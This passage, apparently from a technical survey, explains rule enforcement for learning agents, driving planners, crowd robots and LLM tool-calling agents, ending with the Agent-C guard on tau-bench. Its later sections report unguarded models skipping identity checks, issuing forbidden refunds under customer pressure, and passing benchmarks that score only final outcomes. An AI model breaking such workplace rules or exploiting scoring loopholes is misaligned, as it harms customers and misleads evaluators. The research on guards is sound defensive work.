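The increases add up to 3, the highest debt of the visit. The state has to include $M_t$, because the same debt of one apple adds to the total in the first row but not in the last. Each training update then keeps the new policy close to the old one and bounds how much the expected maximum can grow.

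Limiting the expected maximum brings back some averaging, this time across tasks. An agent that owes nothing on 99 visits and owes for 300 apples on the hundredth has an average maximum of 3. In theory, a limit of zero rules this out, but the algorithm estimates the average from samples, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations are still possible in deployment.

In their 2023 experiments, simulated robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards and pillars, with the cost limit set to zero. The robots ranged from a simple moving point to a humanoid with 17 controls. After training, the method, unlike its competitors, came close to zero violations in the locomotion tasks with simpler robots and with four-legged and two-legged ones. In the humanoid task it had the lowest rate of violations per step, but a higher total per episode than several competitors. The humanoid took wide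 detours around hazards, which made its episodes longer and gave violations more time to add up. A limit on the total and a limit on each step could therefore rank the same two policies differently.

Zhang and colleagues' method from May 2026 gives each state its own price. With a single multiplier, they argue, the penalty is the same everywhere, so the agent becomes too timid in safe places and stays reckless in dangerous ones. They use a neural network to supply a multiplier $\lambda(x)$ for each state $x$. Let $F(x)$ be the discounted number of violations that the current policy will commit from $x$ onwards. The network learns to match the target

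$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x)=\max\{\lambda(x)+\rho F(x),\,0\}$$

where $\rho$ is a penalty factor that grows while violations remain large. Earlier multiplier networks adjusted their internal parameters directly in response to violations, and a correction for one state often spoiled the values for its neighbours. The new method also adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts at once, while the multipliers are still catching up.

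Zhang and colleagues tested eight algorithms on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot environments, and this method had the best overall balance of reward and safety. The earlier multiplier network fluctuated widely during training. In the hardest tasks, where robots had to press buttons among hazards, the other methods either violated the constraint badly or became so cautious that they performed poorly. The proof that the multipliers converge assumes, among other things, that the reward is a concave function of the policy and the cost is a convex one, which may not hold with neural networks.

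In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the requirement from $F(x)\le0$ to $F(x)\le0.1$ to avoid overly cautious policies. With their discount factor of 0.99, a violation certain to happen 230 steps from now adds only $0.99^{230}\approx0.099$ to $F$, so the relaxed limit allows it. This hardly matters for a robot that must brake before an obstacle, because $F$ rises as the obstacle gets closer, but it would matter a great deal for a shopper who takes an apple long after the last chance to pay.

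### States with no safe way out

A limit at every step forbids a violation, but by the time the agent reaches that step, the violation may be unavoidable. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, call a state "potentially unsafe" if every available action might lead to a violation. They find these states with the same kind of backward search that a temporal-logic shield uses to find its winning region. In a shop that closes at a fixed time and refuses returns, both methods forbid the agent from ever taking an apple it hasn't paid for.

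The difference is that the agent starts without a model. Xiong and colleagues let it regard every action as safe until experience shows otherwise. After each episode it updates its list of possible next states and repeats the backward search. It must break the rule sometimes in order to learn, so the aim is to keep the violations few. For a safety threshold $\tau$ and state costs $c(s)$, each step adds

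$$(c(s)-\tau)_+=\max\{c(s)-\tau,\,0\}$$

to the count. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three steps cost 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. A limit on the sum would accept this, because the total of 1.3 is below 1.5. The step-wise count is 0.4, since the two cheap steps do not make up for the expensive one.

Xiong and colleagues prove that the total count grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average violation per step tends to zero. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on that growth rate in general. In a state it believes may be unsafe, their agent ignores the safety costs and pursues the highest reward. This would be a drawback in the shop, because an agent with an unpaid apple near closing time would have no reason to try the till, even though 98% of payments succeed.

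Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a separate recovery policy for such moments, much like the backup policy in RECREG, while the task policy ignores the constraint. A "safety critic" estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr]$$

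Here $c_t$ is 1 if the state breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The recovery policy takes over whenever the task policy proposes an action for which the critic's estimate is above a threshold.

Under rule 2, a well-trained system of this kind would let the agent carry an apple it hadn't paid for around the shop. If the task policy headed for the door, the estimate would rise and the recovery policy would turn the agent back towards the till or the shelf. Some earlier methods required the agent to be able to return to its starting state, but Recovery RL only requires it to reach a nearby safe state, so the agent can put back one apple without undoing the whole visit.

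The critic needs examples of violations before it can predict them. Thananjeyan and colleagues collected some in advance, for example by steering a robot towards the nearest obstacle under controlled conditions. When the recovery policy steps in during training, the task policy learns as if the action it proposed had led to the result. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. Performance also dropped sharply without the examples collected in advance. However, when a robot arm had to extract a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded transitions worked about as well as 20,000.

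In six simulated tasks, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and about three times as many in an obstacle-avoidance task with a physical surgical robot. It did not guarantee safety. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the policy could not avert it. The threshold also applies to each action separately, so small risks can add up over a long task, as they do with a simple probabilistic shield.

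### A running total with a hard ceiling

A budget can also apply at every moment and still take the past into account. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require that the total cost so far never exceeds a budget $B$ at any of the task's $H$ steps:

$$\Pr\Big[\text{for every } k\le H:\ \sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\Big]=1$$

Their example is a car's fuel, which has to last until the next filling station. If the tank runs out before then, the car stops, even if similar trips use less fuel on average or the driver plans to buy more later.

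An average limit is a poor substitute for an anytime limit. In a two-step task with a cost limit of $B$, for example, suppose the first step costs either 0 or $B$, each with probability one half. At the second step, the agent may take an action that costs $B$ and earns a reward. An agent that remembers the first cost can stay within the limit by taking the action only when that cost was zero. An agent that ignores the first cost and takes the action half the time earns the same average reward and has an expected total cost of $B$, so it satisfies the average limit. But its actual total is $2B$ with probability one quarter. To respect the anytime limit without remembering the first cost, an agent could never take the action. Adding the running total to the state solves this problem, and ordinary planning methods then apply.

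This form suits the shop because McMahan and Zhu allow negative costs, which is how they represent refuelling. If taking an apple adds its price and paying subtracts the amount, the running total is the agent's debt. With apples at 1 each and $B=5$, the agent could do this:

| Action | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| take three apples | +3 | 3 |
| take two apples | +2 | 5 |
| pay | −5 | 0 |
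| leave | 0 | 0 |

The debt grows when the agent takes apples and returns to zero when it pays, so a temporary violation doesn't permanently use up the budget. If the rule instead counted the moments when apples were unpaid for, the total could never go back down. The agent may also pay before taking the apples, which briefly makes the total negative, so the rule accepts either order, as does the market of Ligatti and colleagues.

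But "take three apples, leave" also complies, because its total never exceeds 3 and the budget doesn't require the agent to repay its debt. The owner could close this loophole by adding $B$ to the total when the agent goes out of the door and subtracting it when the agent comes back in. Leaving with any debt would then exceed the budget, while leaving with none would bring the total to exactly $B$, so the budget would become equivalent to rule 2.

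It still lets the agent stand in the aisle with its apples forever. Enforcing payment requires a budget that changes with time, for example from 5 during opening hours to 0 at closing. McMahan and Zhu extend their methods to such budgets. Because the limit must hold with probability one and 2% of payments are declined, the agent again cannot take an apple before paying unless the shop accepts returns. If it does, returning an apple also subtracts its price, so the agent can always get back to zero in time. An agent that pays first does not have this problem, because it can take nothing if the terminal declines its card.

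Hard ceilings make planning more difficult than limits on the average do. An agent that passes the items in a shop one by one and must choose the most valuable set within a spending limit is solving the knapsack problem. No known algorithm solves this problem efficiently in every case. McMahan and Zhu use it to prove that planning under anytime constraints is NP-complete, even with one state, two actions and no randomness.

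With two budgets, finding any policy that complies is NP-hard, so accepting a lower reward does not make the problem easy. In the proof, the agent places each number in a series on the left or the right, and each side's budget is half the sum of all the numbers. The agent can comply only if the numbers split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they do is also NP-hard.

The problem can be solved efficiently if the policy may exceed the budget slightly and no single cost is too large. McMahan and Zhu give a method that earns at least as much reward as the best compliant policy and exceeds the budget by no more than a chosen margin. On randomly generated knapsack problems, their exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximate one handled 100 steps in two seconds. An owner who cannot accept any excess can give the approximate method a smaller budget and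 lose some reward.

The exact method is slow mainly when the running total can take very many values, as with arbitrary fractional costs. A debt of up to 50 euros, counted in whole cents, has only 5,001 possible values, so a planner for a single shopper can track them all.

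## Crossing a solid line to pass a stopped vehicle: ranked rules in driving

A truck has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. The car behind it could pass by spending a few seconds in the oncoming lane. If the rule "never cross a solid line" is checked at every step, the car has to wait until someone tows the truck away. The car is in the same position as the shopper under rule 1 ("never hold unpaid goods"). A human driver would probably wait for a gap, pass the truck and return to the lane.

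The car's designer could assign a penalty to each second over the line and limit the total, as in a constrained Markov decision process. But when one total covers several rules, a smaller penalty under one rule can offset a breach of another, and few people would accept a near miss in exchange for two seconds less over the line. Some driving researchers therefore rank the rules and compare whole plans on the most important rule first.

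### The plan that breaks the least

*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) deals with goals that a car can reach only by temporarily breaking a rule. The planner considers only plans that reach the goal without running through an obstacle. Among these, it looks for the plans that break the rules least, and then for the fastest of those.

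To measure how badly a plan breaks a rule, the method divides the plan into segments and finds the cheapest set of segments to delete so that the rest complies. If $d_i$ is the duration of segment $i$ and $w$ the weight of the rule, the plan's "level of unsafety" for that rule is

$$\lambda=\min_I\sum_{i\in I} w\,d_i$$

where $I$ ranges over the sets of segments whose removal leaves a compliant plan. Driving on the wrong side for six seconds therefore counts twice as much as doing so for three. Crossing a centre line is over in a moment, so the planner charges a fixed amount per crossing instead.

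The rules fall into three ranked classes. The first is staying off the sidewalk, the second is not crossing a solid line, and the third includes driving in the correct direction and not crossing a dotted line. The planner adds up the scores within each class and compares plans on the first class, moving to the next class only if they tie. In one simulation, an early plan scored (0, 2, 48.1), with two crossings of a solid line, and a later one scored (0, 1, 25.17). The later plan is better because it crosses a solid line only once, and it would still be better if its third score were 500.

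Weights matter only among rules in the same class. In another simulation, the car had to pass two obstacles, and at first it returned to its own lane between them. Reyes Castro and colleagues then added the dotted-line rule, with a weight of 10 per crossing, compared with 1 per unit of time in the wrong direction. The car now stayed in the oncoming lane until it had passed both obstacles, because one long violation had a lower total penalty than two short ones (84.1 instead of 87.4).

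They also ran the planner on a self-driving golf cart at the National University of Singapore, with the sidewalk, direction and dotted-line rules. The cart moved into the oncoming lane to overtake a stalled car, then returned, although cutting across the oncoming lane would have been shorter.

### Comparing plans with a rulebook

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, generalise this approach. They worked at nuTonomy, a company developing self-driving cars. In their system a rule is a function $r$ that gives each possible outcome a number, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road. A "rulebook" is a set of such rules with a ranking, which may be incomplete. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, wherever $x$ does worse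 on some rule, it does better on a higher one:

$$r(x)>r(y)\;\Rightarrow\;\exists\, r'>r:\; r'(x)<r'(y)$$

Here $r'>r$ means that $r'$ ranks above $r$.

Censi and colleagues are particularly concerned with what a car should do once it has to break a rule. If a speed rule scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any violation, a car that has exceeded the limit cannot improve its score by slowing down again. Scoring the time spent above the limit instead favors a short violation.

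For the car behind the truck, suppose the rulebook contains three rules, from highest to lowest:

1. Stay at least 50 metres from oncoming vehicles while over the line. The score is the number of metres missing.
2. Do not remain stuck. The score is 1 if the car stays behind the truck.
3. Do not cross the line. The score is the number of seconds over it.

The car has four plans:

| Plan | Closest oncoming vehicle | Metres missing | Stuck | Seconds over the line |
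|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the truck | does not apply | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pull out now | 30 m | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| Let one car pass, then pull out and return | 80 m | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Let one car pass, pull out and return late | 60 m | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Pulling out now comes last because it is the only plan that breaks the top rule. Staying put comes third because the car remains stuck. The other two plans tie on the first two rules, and the prompt return ranks first by nine seconds. A weighted sum could produce a different ranking. With penalties of 1 per second and 0.05 per missing metre, pulling out now totals 5 and the prompt return after waiting totals 6, so the car would pull out in front of oncoming traffic.

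When the car reaches the line, a step-level check could not distinguish the last two plans, because they differ only in what happens afterwards. But a plan-level check depends on how the rules are ranked as much as on seeing the whole plan. If the line rule ranked above the rule about getting stuck, the best plan would be to stay behind the truck, and the car would be stuck again. If the designer left those two rules unranked, neither staying put nor crossing and returning promptly would rank higher, so the planner could choose either.

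Censi and colleagues show how the ranking of rules changes a car's path around a stationary vehicle that partly blocks a lane. When clearance from the vehicle ranked above lane keeping, their planner crossed the lane boundary to leave more room. When lane keeping ranked higher, it stayed in the lane and passed closer. Their company's software had about 15 rules at the time, and they estimated that it would need about 200 to fully cover Massachusetts or Singapore.

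### Exceptions and violations

The best plan in the table still scores six seconds on the line rule. It ranks first because the alternatives are worse, but that does not make the crossing legal. If the traffic code lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, that exception should be written into the line rule, so that the crossing scores 0.

The difference affects what the car does. Suppose a police officer waves the car across the line, and the line rule ranks above the rule about getting stuck. The car stays stopped unless the line rule has an exception for police directions, in which case it crosses regardless of how the rule ranks. A step-level check can apply this exception because the officer's signal is a fact about the present moment, but finding out whether a violation is the least bad option requires comparing it with all the other plans.

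Police directions can also forbid what the posted rules allow. In November 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled its cars for a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. In one incident before the recall, a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock, Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

### Can a ranking excuse too much?

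A critic could object that "least bad" becomes an excuse for violations the car could have avoided, since the plan is only the least bad of those the planner considered. Reyes Castro and colleagues' simulated car travels at constant speed, so it cannot stop and wait, and the planner sends it over the line even if the truck is about to move off.

Computing time also limits which plans the planner can find. In one of their simulations, the best plan after 60 seconds had a violation score of 28.3 for the third class of rules. After 120 seconds, the planner had found a much longer route with a score of 1.6. A car that set off with the first plan would have committed a violation that the longer route almost entirely avoids.

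The shop example shows a more serious problem. Suppose the agent's goal is to bring an apple home, but the till has closed for the day. A planner that considers only plans that reach the goal has to choose theft, and would pick the theft with the fewest unpaid moments. To prevent this, the owner has to rank rule 2 ("never leave with unpaid goods") above finishing the task. The planner then ranks going home without an apple above stealing one, and when the till is open, it still ranks buying one above both.

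The ranking can also be objectionable in itself. Censi and colleagues simulated a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car needed about 13 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a crash. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to brake and a slower impact. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault ranked above avoiding those that others caused, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed.

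Reyes Castro and colleagues prove that their planner converges to the best plan as it examines more possibilities, so if a fully compliant route exists, the planner will not settle for a violation in the long run. This helps only if the car has time to compute. Censi and colleagues rank human safety first and regard most other priorities as open to debate. They argue that public regulation, not engineers, should settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. An explicit ranking at least gives regulators something to inspect. Rules that only forbid actions also don't help the car choose when every available outcome is bad, which Censi and colleagues point out sometimes happens.

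The designer can deal with waiting by adding it to the options and changing how the rulebook measures delay. If every second of delay counted, and delay ranked above the line rule, the car would cross the line to save a single second. Suppose instead that only delay beyond 60 seconds counts:

$$r_{\text{delay}}=\max\{0,\ \text{delay}-60\}$$

If the planner expects the truck to leave in 20 seconds, waiting now breaks no rule and is the best plan. If the truck has broken down, the car may cross. Someone has to choose a time limit, as with the deadline for paying in the shop.

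### Robots that freeze in crowds

The 80-metre gap in the table is a prediction. If a planner's predictions make every plan look dangerous, the car will stay behind the truck however sensibly the rules are ranked. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, describe this failure in robots that move through crowds and call it the "freezing robot" problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. They note that a usable path typically exists.

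Many researchers had blamed uncertainty. A simple prediction of where a pedestrian will be becomes vaguer with every second, until the possible positions of a few people cover the whole room. A shield that plans for the worst case has similar trouble. But Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that perfect predictions would not solve the problem. Let $f^R$ be the robot's path, $f$ the paths of the pedestrians, $z$ the observations so far and $c$ the cost of a long path or a collision. A standard planner minimises

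$$J(f^R)=\int c(f^R,f)\,p(f\mid z)\,df$$

The prediction $p(f\mid z)$ does not depend on $f^R$, so in this model people walk the same way whatever the robot does. The robot has to find a path through the space they leave free, and that space runs out as more people enter a room of fixed size.

Suppose three people, each 60 centimetres wide, walk side by side down a corridor 2.4 metres wide, with 15 centimetres between neighbours and at each wall. A robot 50 centimetres wide cannot fit through any of the four gaps. But if the people move closer together, they can open a single gap of 60 centimetres. People often do this for each other, and Trautman and Krause call it "joint collision avoidance".

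Their model therefore predicts the robot's path together with everyone else's. It starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

$$1-\alpha\,e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two, $h$ sets how much room they need, and $\alpha$ is just below 1. With $\alpha=0.99$, the factor is almost 1 when they are far apart, 0.4 when $d=h$ and 0.01 when they collide. Combinations in which the people and the robot all give way a little become the most probable, and the robot follows its part of the best one.

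Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people always make way for the robot, because it would replace paralysis with a loophole, making the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, if a pedestrian keeps coming, the new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around.

Trautman and Krause tested the model on video of pedestrians entering and leaving a university building. Trautman's thesis gives results for ten runs on such a recording from Zurich. In each run, the planners received the start and destination of a real pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. These are the averages in pixels, where 13 pixels is roughly the width of a person's shoulders:

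| | Path length | Closest distance to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Real pedestrians | 378 | 21 |
| Planner that expects cooperation | 370 | 23 |
| Planner that does not | 403 | 28 |

The planner without cooperation usually went around the outside of the crowd. It kept more distance on average, but in two runs it came closer than 13 pixels to someone. The people in the video had made room for the real pedestrian and could not react to a simulated robot, so the test shows only that the cooperative planner anticipated the opening.

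Trautman then ran a robot 488 times in a busy cafeteria at Caltech. At densities near one person per square metre, a version of the cooperative planner that also modelled people's possible destinations did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, which suggests that overcautious prediction can make a robot more dangerous as well as slower. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

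The problem was still open in 2026. *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots published in November, describes it much as Trautman and Krause did. *HiCrowd* (2026) measured how often robots froze among simulated pedestrians who reacted to them and recorded pedestrians who did not. Its method makes the robot follow the flow of people going its way. Robots using this method froze least in every setting, while the older methods in the comparison could still bring the robot to a stop.

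Researchers also disagree in practice about how simulated people should behave. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), the simulated people ignore the robot, so that it cannot succeed by pushing through. This prevents the loophole but also removes the cooperation that Trautman and Krause consider essential. The simulation has 20 people in a square 12 metres wide, about 0.14 per square metre, which is far less crowded than the Caltech cafeteria. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations do not test crowds denser than those used in development, so it is unclear whether their success would carry over to denser ones.

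### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

A check can also stop vehicles that have a good plan. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights, so the checks were a contributing cause.

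Each request was reasonable on its own, but all depended on the same staff. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, and after an hour a car that asks for help has to wait 15 minutes. Cars that wait in traffic also block others. Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and suggests that such a jam may be hard to clear if the system treats each car as independent.

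The number of cars that stalled is unknown. Officials asked Waymo for it in January 2026, but the company declined to answer, citing trade secrets, as Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It did acknowledge a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. Cars can also stall for reasons other than an overly strict check. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes traffic jams in November 2026 that began when robotaxis could not get through flooded streets.

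Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the outage, it began to send the cars information about regional power failures. A Waymo manager told city leaders that in such an outage the cars no longer need to contact remote staff at each dark light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. One message to the fleet can replace thousands of separate checks. But it also removes a safeguard at any dark intersection with another hazard that the car fails to detect, such as a fallen cable across the road.

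## Rules about order for a customer-service agent: Agent-C

Many workplace rules specify the order in which things must be done. A shop assistant must confirm who a customer is before opening that customer's account, because disclosing the account to the wrong person can't be undone. The same rules apply to a tool-calling agent, which is a language model connected to software functions called tools. The model acts by writing a structured request, such as a call to `get_order_details` with an order number. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step.

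*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, a guard that uses a logic solver to check each tool call against the trace so far before the call runs. This suits a rule like "identify the customer first". It is less obvious how such a guard should handle "pay for what you take", because an agent that has just taken an apple has not paid yet.

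### A shop with simulated customers

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the benchmark described in *τ-bench* (2024), which has 115 retail tasks, such as returns and exchanges, and 50 airline tasks. Each part has databases, tools, written rules and a language model that plays the customer. The retail agent must identify customers by email, or by name and postcode, even if they supply a user ID. It needs an explicit "yes" before it changes an order, and it may send refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The airline agent may not change the flights in a basic economy booking, but the airline's tools do not enforce this rule.

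The benchmark scores a task by comparing the final database with the correct one, as *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) explains. This leaves a loophole, because an agent can open an order without identifying the customer and still pass if it then makes the right exchange. On the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) found in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* that 97–99% of the runs Claude 3.7 passed broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Kamath and colleagues therefore report both conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules, and utility, the share in which it obeyed them and completed the task.

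### From a rule to a blocked call

Agent-C's rule language has five basic forms, which the designer can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

| Form | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Before(P, c, Q, d) | If the agent calls P and condition c holds, it has already made a call to Q that meets condition d |
| After(P, c, Q, d) | If the agent calls P and c holds, it later makes a call to Q that meets d |
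| Seq(P, c, Q, d) | The trace contains a call to P and a later call to Q that meet the conditions |
| Forall(P, c) | Every call to P meets c |
| Exists(P, c) | At least one call to P meets c |

Each form translates into a logical formula about positions in the trace. Before and After, for example, differ only in the direction of one inequality:

$$\text{Before:}\quad \forall t\;\bigl[(T_t=P\wedge c)\rightarrow\exists t'<t:\;(T_{t'}=Q\wedge d)\bigr]$$

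$$\text{After:}\quad \forall t\;\bigl[(T_t=P\wedge c)\rightarrow\exists t'>t:\;(T_{t'}=Q\wedge d)\bigr]$$

Here $T_t$ is the tool the agent calls at position $t$. A condition in a Before rule can also use the output of the earlier call, or query the database through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. The authentication rule does both. Before the agent calls `get_order_details`, it must have looked up the customer, the lookup must have found someone, and the database must list that person as the order's owner.

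The check then works as follows:

1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C checks that the arguments have the right types and runs any database queries that the rules need.
3. It translates the trace, the proposed call and the rules into formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.
4. If Z3 finds that they can, the call runs and Agent-C adds it to the trace.
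5. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. After a set number of failures, it records an error message for the model to read at its next step.

In one task, a customer named Aarav Anderson gave his name, postcode and order number and wanted to exchange two tea kettles. The agent, running on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, first proposed calling `get_order_details`. The trace contained no customer lookup, and no later action could put one before this call, so Agent-C rejected it. The agent then called `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, which identified him, and completed the exchange without breaking a rule.

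With an open-weight model, Agent-C can get a second attempt by returning to the point just before the tool's name and making the rejected choice less likely. Commercial providers do not release all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to request a whole new call. On the retail tasks, Qwen3-8B achieved a utility of 42.1% with the first method and 36.5% with the second, and conformance was 100% for both.

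### Whether a later duty blocks the first action

Agent-C blocks a call only if it would lead to an irreparable violation. An After rule such as rule 3 ("the agent eventually pays for everything it takes") therefore does not block the first action, and the agent may take the apple because a trace that continues with "pay" would comply. Kamath and colleagues also describe an agent as compliant if its trace satisfies the rules at every step. Taken literally, this description is stricter than their formal definition and would forbid "take", because the trace "take" contains no payment.

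Agent-C checks whether the agent has paid only when the agent tries to finish. It then adds an end marker to the trace, after which no calls can follow, and runs the solver again. If a payment is still missing, the run ends in an error state. This records the violation but doesn't repair it, and the agent still has the apple. The paper's main theorem guarantees compliance only for runs that end without this error. Agent-C allows "take" even though the debt may go unpaid, because a halting monitor can rule that out only by blocking "take".

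The shop's three rules could look like this in Agent-C's language, if each apple has its own number:

1. Never hold unpaid goods: `Before(take(item=i), True, f:pay(item=j), i == j && output(f) == "accepted")`
2. Never leave with unpaid goods: `Before(leave(shopper=s), True, enter(shopper=r), r == s && state(amount_owed(s)) == 0)`
3. Eventually pay: `After(take(item=i), True, pay(item=j), i == j)`

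The second rule mentions `enter` only because a Before rule needs an earlier call to refer to. The debt comes from the shop's database at the moment the agent tries to leave. If each rule applies alone, an agent that has entered the shop gets these results:

| Agent attempts | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| take, pay, leave | blocks "take" | allows everything | allows everything |
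| take, leave | blocks "take" | blocks "leave" | allows both, then reports an error at the end |
| take, pay (card declined), leave | blocks "take" | blocks "leave" | allows everything and reports no error |

The last entry is a loophole. An After rule cannot refer to the output of a future call or to the future state of the database, so any call to `pay` satisfies the rule, even if the payment fails. The owner can work around this by adding a tool, `record_sale`. The After rule would then require a later call to `record_sale`, and a Before rule would allow that call only after the terminal has accepted a payment.

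Combining rules can also expose a violation earlier. Suppose the agent makes a single visit and cannot pay once it is outside. The owner can express this with a negated Seq rule that forbids "leave" followed by "pay". Under this rule and rule 3, "take" is still allowed. But if the agent then tries to leave without paying, no continuation can satisfy both rules, because rule 3 requires a later payment and the new rule forbids it. Agent-C therefore blocks "leave", which it would not do under either rule alone.

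Without such a rule, the solver treats every future call as possible. In a shop that closes at a fixed time, refuses returns and may shut its till at any moment, a worst-case shield blocks "take" all day. Agent-C allows "take" because at least one continuation includes a payment. The honest shopper gets its apple on most days, but the owner bears the loss if the till stays shut.

The solver can cause paralysis if it runs out of time, because Agent-C discards any call for which the solver has not found a compliant continuation. Kamath and colleagues set a time limit of two minutes. If the rules contradict each other, no trace complies and Agent-C blocks every call.

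Other guards do more to enforce later duties. Xiao and colleagues' ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duty at the end of the session and records a failure only if the agent still does not perform it. A designer can also require the duty to be the agent's next action, and ContrAgent then rejects any other action. This would enforce immediate payment, but like the market machine of Ligatti and colleagues, it would stop a shopper from browsing between taking an apple and paying. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard of the same name that also blocks calls whose preconditions fail and judges later duties when the run ends.

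Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, avoid the wait by checking a whole plan before the first tool call. Their agent writes its plan as a restricted Python program. The checker converts the program into a finite model and tests rules such as "every open ticket must eventually be closed" on all its possible paths. It would reject "take, leave" before the agent took the apple, and it returns the path that breaks the rule so that the agent can repair the plan. The method needs an agent that can commit to a program in advance. The model also simplifies loops by letting them stop or continue at any point, so it includes runs that the real program could never produce. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that this can block safe plans. For example, the checker might reject a program that pays for apples one by one in a loop, because the loop in the model can stop before the last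 payment.

### Results on retail and airline tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both since superseded. Alongside the 165 ordinary tasks, they wrote 34 adversarial ones in which the customer pushes for something the rules forbid. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. On the ordinary tasks alone, the unguarded models were more compliant, especially in retail:

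| Model | Tasks | Conformance, unguarded | Utility, unguarded | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that overall utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Pooling the paper's results for the ordinary tasks gives lower figures, 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5, and the abstract of the conference version uses these. Both sets show gains of between three and five percentage points.

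Agent-C may still have prevented some customers from getting legitimate results, because these gains are net figures and newly completed tasks can offset lost ones. Utility also gives no credit for a task that the agent completes while breaking a rule. An unguarded agent that makes the right exchange but skips the identity check scores zero, and so does a guarded agent that gives up after a blocked call, although only the first customer gets the exchange. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed about a fifth of the retail tasks and more than half of the airline tasks. The published scores do not separate failures that the guard caused from the model's own mistakes.

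The benefit is clearer in the adversarial tasks. In one, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to a PayPal account and threatens to complain if the agent refuses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund when it ran without Agent-C, but with Agent-C it refused and passed the case to a human. Across the 17 adversarial retail tasks, it completed the forbidden goal in 5 without Agent-C and in none with it.

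Kamath and colleagues also compared Agent-C with two other guards, using open-weight Qwen3 models as agents. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for rules with three parts: an event that triggers the rule, a condition to test and a response, such as asking the user to confirm. *DynaGuard* (2025) presents a language model that judges behaviour against rules in plain English. In the comparison, both guards rejected any call that they judged to be in violation. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on the ordinary tasks:

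| Guard | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
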